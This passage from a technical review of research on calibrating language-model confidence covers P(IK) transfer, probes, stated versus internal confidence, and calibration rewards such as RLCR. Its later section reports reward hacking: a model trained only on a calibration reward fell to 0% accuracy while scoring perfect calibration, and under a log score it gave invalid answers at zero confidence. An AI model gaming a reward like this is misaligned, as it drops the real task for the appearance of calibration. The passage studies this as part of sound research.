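| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

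Both scores use the yes/no labels discussed earlier, so even a perfect prediction of the success rate would not get a Brier score of 0.

On held-out trivia, P(IK) separated the questions well, and training on the other tasks as well did no harm.

Arithmetic is the clearest case where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was on the wrong scale. The AUROC of the trivia-trained version was 0.928, higher than on trivia, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. Suppose, for example, that half the problems are easy sums the model always gets right, and half are hard multiplications it always gets wrong. If P(IK) is 0.4 for every sum and 0.1 for every multiplication, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but the Brier score is (0.6² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.185. A developer with some graded arithmetic problems could correct these P(IK) values by recalibration.

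The high AUROC on arithmetic may also be partly due to the choice of questions. The test mixed one-digit sums with products of three-digit numbers, and telling those apart is easier than telling which of two similar trivia questions a model can answer.

On LAMBADA, both the separation and the scale were poor. The AUROC of 0.606 isn't far above chance, and the Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every passage a confidence of 0.5. For example, a model that could complete 65% of the passages but gave each one a P(IK) of 0.2 would have a Brier score of 0.65 × 0.8² + 0.35 × 0.2² = 0.43. Raising every value to 0.65 would reduce the score to about 0.23, but further improvement would require better separation, which recalibration can't supply.

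Python had a lower (better) Brier score than arithmetic, 0.164 against 0.194, although P(IK) was much worse at separating the Python tasks the model could solve from those it couldn't. The difference in Brier scores may only reflect how many of the questions the model can answer, which the researchers' table doesn't give. If the model could write 20% of the functions, a constant confidence of 0.2 would score 0.16. The low Python score is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence is useful.

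GSM8k has the same problem. Kadavath and colleagues warn that its Brier scores are somewhat misleading because they mostly reflect problems that the model gets wrong and assigns a low P(IK). Even the improved score of 0.121 would be worse than the score from assigning 0 to every problem if the model could reliably solve fewer than 12% of them. The rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 is better evidence that broader training helped. It is also the only improvement in the table that involves transfer, though GSM8k may not be very different from the broader training data, which included arithmetic that word problems also require.

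### What the calibration plots show

On held-out trivia, the larger models' curves are close to the line y = x, while the smallest models have larger errors. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the largest model's P(IK) matches its accuracy.

The trivia-trained version was underconfident on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Most of its points lie above the line, meaning it answered correctly more often than P(IK) predicted. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, which explains the very poor Brier score.

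On GSM8k, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia alone but overconfident after training on all four tasks, although the researchers judge that calibration improved overall. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and answered the same problems, so a rule for predicting the error on a new task, such as "confidence is too low on unfamiliar questions", would have failed after a change in the training data.

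The paper contradicts itself about LAMBADA. In the main text, the researchers write that training on all four tasks fixed the low P(IK) values, but in the caption to the appendix plot they cite, they call calibration extremely poor, with P(IK) too small for all predictions. The scores fit the main text better. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the difference between mean confidence and the fraction of "yes" labels, so the score of 0.108 after training on all four tasks means that this difference was at most 0.33. For the trivia-trained version, the limit is 0.66. The caption's description probably refers to the trivia-trained version, whose results appear in the same figure.

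After confidence training on trivia, larger models generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, and their calibration tended to be better too. But even at 52 billion parameters, training on a task directly gave much better confidence estimates for it than training on trivia.

### Adding an article or a hint

Helpful information in the prompt can also make a question easier. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on questions without such information, then tested whether P(IK) would rise when they added some.

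P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They then ran the same comparison on TriviaQA questions, which come with relevant Wikipedia articles, and cut very long articles to 7,000 tokens. Adding an article raised average P(IK), and short articles raised it more. The researchers suggest that the answer is easier to find in a short article.

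The increase is in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether 78% was calibrated. Checking that would have required sampling answers to the question with the article in the prompt and calculating the success rate. All the articles were also relevant, so this test alone can't rule out that P(IK) rises whenever the prompt contains a long passage on the right subject.

A second test, on GSM8k, did include unhelpful text. The hints were worked solutions, and the researchers cut them off at different points to control how much they gave away. A longer part of the solution generally produced a higher P(IK), more consistently for the version trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. With the four-task version, they then compared three kinds of hint:

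| Hint | Where it came from | Effect on P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A correct solution to the problem | Highest P(IK) |
| Bad | The model's own reasoning from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer | Lower than with a good hint, but the model was still partly fooled |
| Irrelevant | A solution to a different problem | P(IK) fell |

The fall after irrelevant hints is good evidence that P(IK) doesn't simply rise with the amount of text that looks like mathematics. The result for bad hints is less reassuring. A wrong solution probably makes a model more likely to answer incorrectly, so P(IK) should fall below its value without a hint. A user who pastes a flawed solution into the prompt could therefore get a higher P(IK) when the model is more likely to fail.

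### Limits of the 2022 experiment

Kadavath and colleagues used only five datasets in their work with sampled answers, and they describe their findings on generalization as limited in power and scope. Trivia was also the only task they trained on by itself, so we can't tell from this experiment whether arithmetic or code would have been a better starting point.

All the models in this experiment were base models. The researchers expected fine-tuned models to be less well calibrated and thought some of their methods might not work as well on them. The plots are better evidence about calibration than the Brier scores, because the scores use yes/no labels. The experiment doesn't show whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or how hard a question is in general. The researchers examined that separately by comparing two models.

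### Replications on later models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that the 2022 researchers released no code. Their own study is the closest later counterpart, although its method is simpler. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they averaged the model's activations on trivia questions it got right and, separately, on those it got wrong. They then used the difference between the two averages to score new questions.

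The ranges of AUROC across the six models were:

| Test | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Countries that cities belong to | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GSM8k | 0.50 | 0.60 |

As in 2022, a score trained on trivia worked well on arithmetic and poorly on GSM8k's word problems. AUROC on GSM8k stayed near chance however many trivia questions were used for training, and about 2,560 questions were enough to match the results of training on all 48,540. Using a larger model did not help either. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six, had the highest AUROC on trivia and the lowest on GSM8k, 0.499.

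These scores aren't probabilities, so the study measured separation, not calibration. It also scored each question on a single answer at temperature 0 instead of a success rate over sampled answers.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* fills both gaps. Its researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from three newer models and trained a linear layer on each model's activations to predict the success rate. They calculated the Brier score against that rate instead of a yes/no label, so a perfect prediction would score 0. The newer models solve nearly all of GSM8k, which makes it a very different test from the one in 2022:

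| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on GSM8k | Most that a constant confidence of 1 could score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 93.3% | 0.138 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.8% | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The last column follows from the accuracy. If every problem gets a confidence of 1, a problem with success rate r adds (1 − r)² to the sum, and (1 − r)² is never more than 1 − r. The average therefore can't exceed the model's overall error rate.

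For Olmo and Qwen, confidence trained on trivia did much worse on GSM8k than always reporting 1. Qwen's error was mostly underconfidence. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.064 of its 0.241 score, because always reporting 1 can't score more than that, so at least 0.177 must come from problems where confidence was too low. The 2022 model was also mostly underconfident on GSM8k after training on trivia, even though GSM8k was hard for it and is easy for Qwen.

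The score of 0.027 for gpt-oss-20b is weak evidence of transfer, because the model solves nearly every problem and any method that gives high confidence throughout will score well. AIME, a set of competition problems, is a better test because the model solves only 69% of them. The trivia-trained layer scored 0.151 there, worse than the 0.097 for a layer trained on earlier AIME problems.

Layers trained on GSM8k and tested on facts made much larger errors, this time by being overconfident. The factual test was SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the three models answer correctly only 2 to 4% of the time. The layers' Brier scores there were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.86, which are possible only if they gave high confidence to many questions the models got wrong. A constant confidence of 0 would have scored below 0.04 for every model. Layers trained on SimpleQA scored between 0.44 and 0.85 on GSM8k,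 so their confidence was far too low. A plausible explanation is that each layer partly learned how often the model succeeds on its training set, and kept giving similar values elsewhere.

This explanation suggests training on both easy and hard material. In the same study, the researchers trained layers on trivia and GSM8k together. On GSM8k, these layers did nearly as well as specialized ones, and on trivia they did better than the trivia-trained layers for two of the three models. On MMLU and GPQA, two exam sets outside both training subjects, they beat the layers trained on trivia alone in only three of six comparisons. Adding a second subject made confidence more accurate on that subject but did not reliably improve it on others.

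### Does it matter that the model stays frozen?

Both replications left the language model unchanged, whereas Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned all of it. Leaving the model unchanged could make the replications' results look worse than necessary. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without changes to the model. They collected about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, graded the answers of several LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, and trained a predictor for each model to estimate whether a given answer was right. In one version, they trained only a small network that took the model's activations as input. In another, they also trained a modest number of added weights that changed the model's internal processing.

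The network trained on fixed activations did not transfer well from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. The version with added weights did, and it even outperformed a fixed-activation network trained on open-ended questions. It performed about as well on social science as on other subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science.

These results are more encouraging than those of the trivia experiment, but the task was easier because the model could see a proposed answer and its training data already covered many subjects and formats. That variety may matter more for the better transfer than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning alone can't explain it, because the 2022 researchers fine-tuned their whole model and still got poor calibration outside trivia.

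Fine-tuning on trivia can improve a model's reports of whether it knows facts it learned separately. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, first trained a small Qwen2.5 model on facts about invented events. Then, using only TriviaQA, they trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knew the answer to a question. They used d′ to measure how well these responses separated questions the model got right from those it got wrong. A d′ of 0 means "yes" was equally common for both. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which is about what it would be if, for example, the model said "yes" to 63% of the questions it answered correctly and 37% of those it didn't. The gain was modest, but it can't have come from memorizing which of the invented events the model knew about, since the training included no questions about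 whether it knew them.

Park and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate problem, because success at it depends on a series of steps whose outcomes may be hard to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this even without a change of subject. They trained linear layers on maths problems to predict, before gpt-oss-20b wrote anything, whether the most common of its five answers would be right. When they raised the model's reasoning setting from low to high, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of the predictions fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

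A small non-linear network recovered most of this loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, so the activations still contained useful information. The non-linear network didn't help when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success rates on a set of competition problems, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear layer and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear network. Confidence on a reasoning task can therefore be unreliable even when the questions are familiar, because the model's activations before it starts to reason may contain less information about whether it will succeed.

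## What trained confidence tracks: knowledge, difficulty or consistency

A confidence layer learns to output numbers that match the model's success rate on the training questions, and several signals can produce that match. A layer trained on trivia could respond to the topic, because the model does better on capital cities than on minor composers. The topic would help it estimate accuracy on other trivia questions but not on Python functions. A layer that responded to an internal state common to correct answers on any subject might work on code too.

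There are three main candidates for the signal. *Own knowledge* is information about whether this particular model can answer the question. *General difficulty* is how hard the question is for models of its kind. *Output consistency* is how concentrated the model's answers are on a single option, whether or not that option is right. The table shows the confidence that each signal would suggest:

| Kind of question | Own knowledge | General difficulty | Output consistency |
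|---|---|---|---|
| A famous fact that nearly every model has learned | High | High | High |
| An obscure fact that this model never learned, so its guesses vary | Low | Low | Low |
| An obscure fact that this model happened to learn | High | Low | High |
| A fact that most models get right but this one always gets wrong | Low | High | High |

The three signals agree on famous facts and on obscure ones that the model never learned. If a trivia test consists mostly of questions about such facts, a layer could use any of them and still produce a good calibration plot.

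### Own knowledge or general difficulty?

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and identical architecture. They pretrained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained both models to give P(IK) on trivia and picked out the test questions that only one of them answered correctly:

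| Test questions | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| The 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same set of questions. However, the averages differed by only about 0.06, and each model's average was below 0.5 even on the questions it got right.

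The researchers also crossed the training. They fine-tuned each model to predict A's success rates and, separately, B's:

| Model they fine-tuned | AUROC for predicting A | AUROC for predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Only B predicted itself better than the other model did. This may be because B was the better starting point in general, which would hide A's advantage at predicting itself and enlarge B's. Averaged over the two models being predicted, starting from a model's own weights rather than the other's raised AUROC by about 0.013.

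*Generalized Correctness Models* reports no such advantage in two larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is a fairly weak test, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen did better than Llama. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it check the answer.

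The same researchers then trained one Qwen3-8B model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the general predictor had about eight times as much training data. But it also outperformed a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers at predicting whether Phi-3-mini was right (0.88 against 0.85), even though its own training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini.

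This general predictor transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. After training on MMLU, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.90, as high as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. It still separated answers that were likely to be right from those that weren't, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were right.

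Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide a model's knowledge of itself. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used a different model's activations on the same question. The three main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. When Gemma succeeds, Llama probably does too, so a probe using Gemma's activations can predict Llama's results fairly well without any information specific to Llama.

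On the full test sets, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the target's own activations gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still gave no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving a fact from memory.

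The advantage is small. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, added to the comparison, the gaps on TriviaQA were between 0.015 and 0.034 of AUROC. Gemma's AUROC was about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50, or chance, with the best alternative. The gap may also overstate how much a model's own activations add. On these questions the other model fails whenever the target succeeds, so any trace of the other model's own success in its activations pushes the prediction the wrong way. Such a trace would still be evidence of model-specific information, but it widens the gap by handicapping the other model's probe as well as by helping the target's.

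Studies of whether models have special access to other facts about their behavior also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about both models' behavior. Each model predicted its own behavior only as well as the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Both studies are only indirect evidence about confidence, since neither tested predictions of whether an answer is right.

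### Accuracy or consistency?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tested whether trained confidence follows a model's accuracy or its output consistency. They used ten open models, nine with 3 to 9 billion parameters and one, Phi-4, with 14 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the researchers could calculate both quantities from the letters' probabilities instead of sampling. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct letter. Output consistency is

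1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model divides its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

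The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (a collection of medical exam questions), and 120,000 arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. They used four-option and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems, which made five datasets including MedMCQA. In each dataset, they held out entire topics for testing, such as ophthalmology and physiology in MedMCQA. They chose these topics so that the models were about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions.

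Researchers added an output layer to each model and fine-tuned it, along with a small set of extra weights, to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics rose from 0.04 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The 0.04 is for percentages that the models wrote out without this fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from replacing a written number with an output layer.

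For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, but it was far too high on many questions where the model almost never picked the right answer. Confidence was slightly low where accuracy was intermediate and about right where accuracy was high, so the plot of confidence against accuracy formed a U. The plot of confidence against consistency was nearly a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94.

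Confidence would form this U if it tracked consistency. The model concentrates its probability on the right option when accuracy is near 1, and often on a wrong one when accuracy is near 0, so consistency is high at both ends and lower in the middle. Tracking consistency would also explain why confidence never fell below 0.25, the chance level for four options. A model with a consistency of 0 has an accuracy of exactly 0.25, and consistency does not show when accuracy is lower than that.

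On arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected that this was because the held-out arithmetic problems were so similar to the training problems. The held-out problems involved multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set included multiplication by longer numbers, as well as addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers. Ophthalmology is much less similar to the other medical topics.

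To check this, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. They subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so a positive difference means that confidence followed accuracy more closely:

| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

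Confidence trained on medicine followed consistency rather than accuracy on arithmetic problems. If these problems simply made accuracy easy to predict, it should have followed accuracy. Confidence trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the questions were about science or medicine.

The researchers then used a separate model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to measure how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of this correlation may just reflect the contrast between arithmetic and the other subjects, since the arithmetic problems are all worded alike.

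Confidence also began to follow consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it followed accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. Yax and colleagues compare this to knowing someone's taste in films, which doesn't necessarily reveal their taste in food. On their account, the confidence layer learns how well the model does on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could, and relies on consistency for other kinds.

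The researchers first put the confidence layer at the end of the network, where the activations directly determine the answer probabilities. Consistency might be easy to predict only there. When they repeated the training with the layer halfway through the network, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy much more closely than consistency, but it no longer did after the change. Its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

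Consistency can't explain all the transfer failures described earlier. In the 2022 experiment, P(IK) trained on trivia was low on the LAMBADA story passages, including many that the model completed correctly in most samples. Its answers to those passages must have been consistent, so a confidence score that tracked consistency would have been high. The 2022 models wrote their own answers, whereas Yax and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions, so what trained confidence tracks may depend on the question format.

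### Errors that a model always repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling more answers won't reveal the mistake. A confidence layer that uses only consistency can't reveal it either, because it assigns the same confidence to all equally consistent answers, right or wrong.

Such a layer can still be calibrated on familiar questions. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.97 on one of four options in each of 100 medical questions and splits the rest evenly. If its favored option is right in 80 of them, the average accuracy of its sampled answers is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78, and a layer that outputs 0.78 every time is calibrated. On a new subject, the model might be just as consistent but favor the right option only half the time. Its average accuracy would then be 0.49, but the layer would still output 0.78 because the model's consistency hasn't changed.

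Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They looked at the wrong answers that models gave at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more answers to each of those questions. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then measured how well several methods separated right answers from each type of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions:

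| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Agreement among samples was worse than chance at finding repeated errors. The probes did better, so the model's activations contained some useful information beyond the consistency of its answers. Part of that advantage depended on training on similar questions, because the probe trained on trivia had a lower AUROC than the one trained on science.

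A second model helps because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that better models make.

Written reasoning can also make errors more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, a change that leaves the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on the science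 questions of GPQA-Diamond.

Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which they got fewer than half of eight samples right was 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on. So agreement isn't necessarily a worse guide overall, even though a reasoning model's samples are more likely to agree on the wrong answer when it is wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability on the written answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. A confidence formula that uses this probability could therefore rank answers backwards if it is fitted in one mode and applied in the other.

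### How well internal signals transfer

The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, described earlier, carried over from trivia to other factual questions and simple arithmetic but stayed near chance on GSM8k. The researchers compared them with predictors that used only the question's text, which a separate model converted into a list of numbers. On trivia, the text-based predictors had a higher AUROC than the probes for five of the six models. On arithmetic, their AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.53, compared with 0.78 to 0.86 for the probes. The text-based predictors had probably learned which trivia topics the models often got wrong, which helps little with arithmetic.

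This shows that activations contain information that transfers better than a general representation of the question's text. It doesn't show that the information is private to the model, because Ashuach and colleagues got similar results from another model's activations on their full test sets.

How a researcher labels the training data can also affect transfer. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed a task to prevent such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Each word followed half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so the probe couldn't predict the label from the answer's length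 alone or the added word alone.

They trained these probes on TriviaQA only, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.76 on held-out TriviaQA questions, 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another factual dataset, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which covers obscure people and things. Conventional probes, trained to predict directly whether the answer was right, did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models but worse in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma, the conventional probe scored 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on HaluEval, while the new one scored 0.76 and 0.74. Choosing by the TriviaQA score alone would have favored the probe that transferred less well. The two kinds of probe also took activations from different points in the text, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

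Transfer varies between models too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports on probes trained on each of three datasets and tested on the other two. The Llama probes were more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and 15.2 points on the others. The Gemma and Qwen probes were, on average, less accurate than that guess on new datasets. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports highly inconsistent improvements in calibration when a similar method was transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

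Most of these probe results measure discrimination rather than calibration, so a developer still needs graded answers from the new dataset to find out how often answers with a given score are right.

### The gap between the internal signal and stated confidence

A model's activations may contain a good signal of its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families. They sampled 50 answers to each question, then fitted one linear formula to predict the success rate from the activations and another to predict the percentage the model states when asked how confident it is.

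Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations along the accuracy direction would therefore barely change the confidence that the second formula predicts.

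Two directions at right angles can still give correlated readings if the activations tend to vary along both at once, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The two sets were about as far apart as random ones. After they removed all ten stated-confidence directions, the accuracy formula kept 72 to 96% of its explanatory power. Stated confidence and the internal accuracy signal therefore appear largely separate, at least in this model.

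The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations on low-accuracy questions from those on high-accuracy questions, did the same for low and high stated confidence, and compared the two resulting directions. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the cosine between the directions rose to 0.26 in one of the later layers. When it asked for a rating and a solution in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning interfering with the confidence signal, but the instruction to do both tasks seems to have been enough to cause it. Their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

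They then used the internal signal to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they estimated the success rate from the model's activations, then shifted the activations along the stated-confidence direction until the model wrote a percentage close to that estimate. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The correction can only be as good as the estimated success rate, and the researchers did not report calibration on a subject that the estimation formula had not been fitted on.

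## Rewarding models for calibrated confidence, and whether the gain transfers

Miao and Ungar corrected stated confidence by shifting a model's activations while it ran. A developer can instead train the model to state better-calibrated confidence.

The older method is supervised training on graded answers, which Kapoor and colleagues used to build their predictors in a 2024 paper. They argued that prompting alone doesn't produce good calibration, and found that a thousand graded examples were enough to beat methods without such training. Many of the tuned models could also judge other models' answers. In a slide presentation of the work, Kapoor and colleagues add that the transfer to new subjects didn't seem to come just from guessing a question's difficulty from its topic. Such a predictor judges answers that already exist, so training it doesn't change how many of them are right.

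Reinforcement learning grades new answers during training instead of relying on a fixed set of graded answers. The developer samples several responses to each training question, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely. If the model gets better at the task, its grades change too.

### Why a reward for correct answers doesn't teach doubt

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, q, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether q is 1 or 0.1. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so training favors the guess.

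Suppose the reward is 1 − (q − c)² instead. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the confidence equals the true probability. Statisticians call any score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. For p = 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while 0.5 earns 0.75 and 1 earns 0.70. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score of a single answer.

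### The easiest way to be calibrated

When q = p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p). A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.76, but it earns 1 if it writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0. The reward therefore encourages the model to become the perfectly calibrated but always-wrong model described earlier.

Adding the correctness reward c blocks this solution. The average total becomes

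p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²,

which rises with p. The honest answer now earns 1.36, and the nonsense still earns 1.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward, c − (q − c)², is the same apart from the constant 1. The paper proves that this reward is highest on average when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that answer's true probability of being right. A similar result holds for other proper scoring rules if the score is bounded and the correctness reward is large enough. The result fails for the logarithmic score, which adds log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With that score and a correctness reward of 1, an honest answer earns less on average than nonsense with a confidence of 0, unless the honest answer's probability of being right is above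 about 0.65.

Both failures occurred in experiments. When Damani and colleagues further trained a model with 63% accuracy on the calibration reward alone, its accuracy fell to 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. They also built a toy task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, while the one trained with the Brier reward was right 34% of the time. The logarithmic score didn't cause a collapse on real questions, though, so models don't always exploit a loophole in the reward.

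The theorem covers only the questions used in training, so transfer has to be tested.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense:

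| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
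| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

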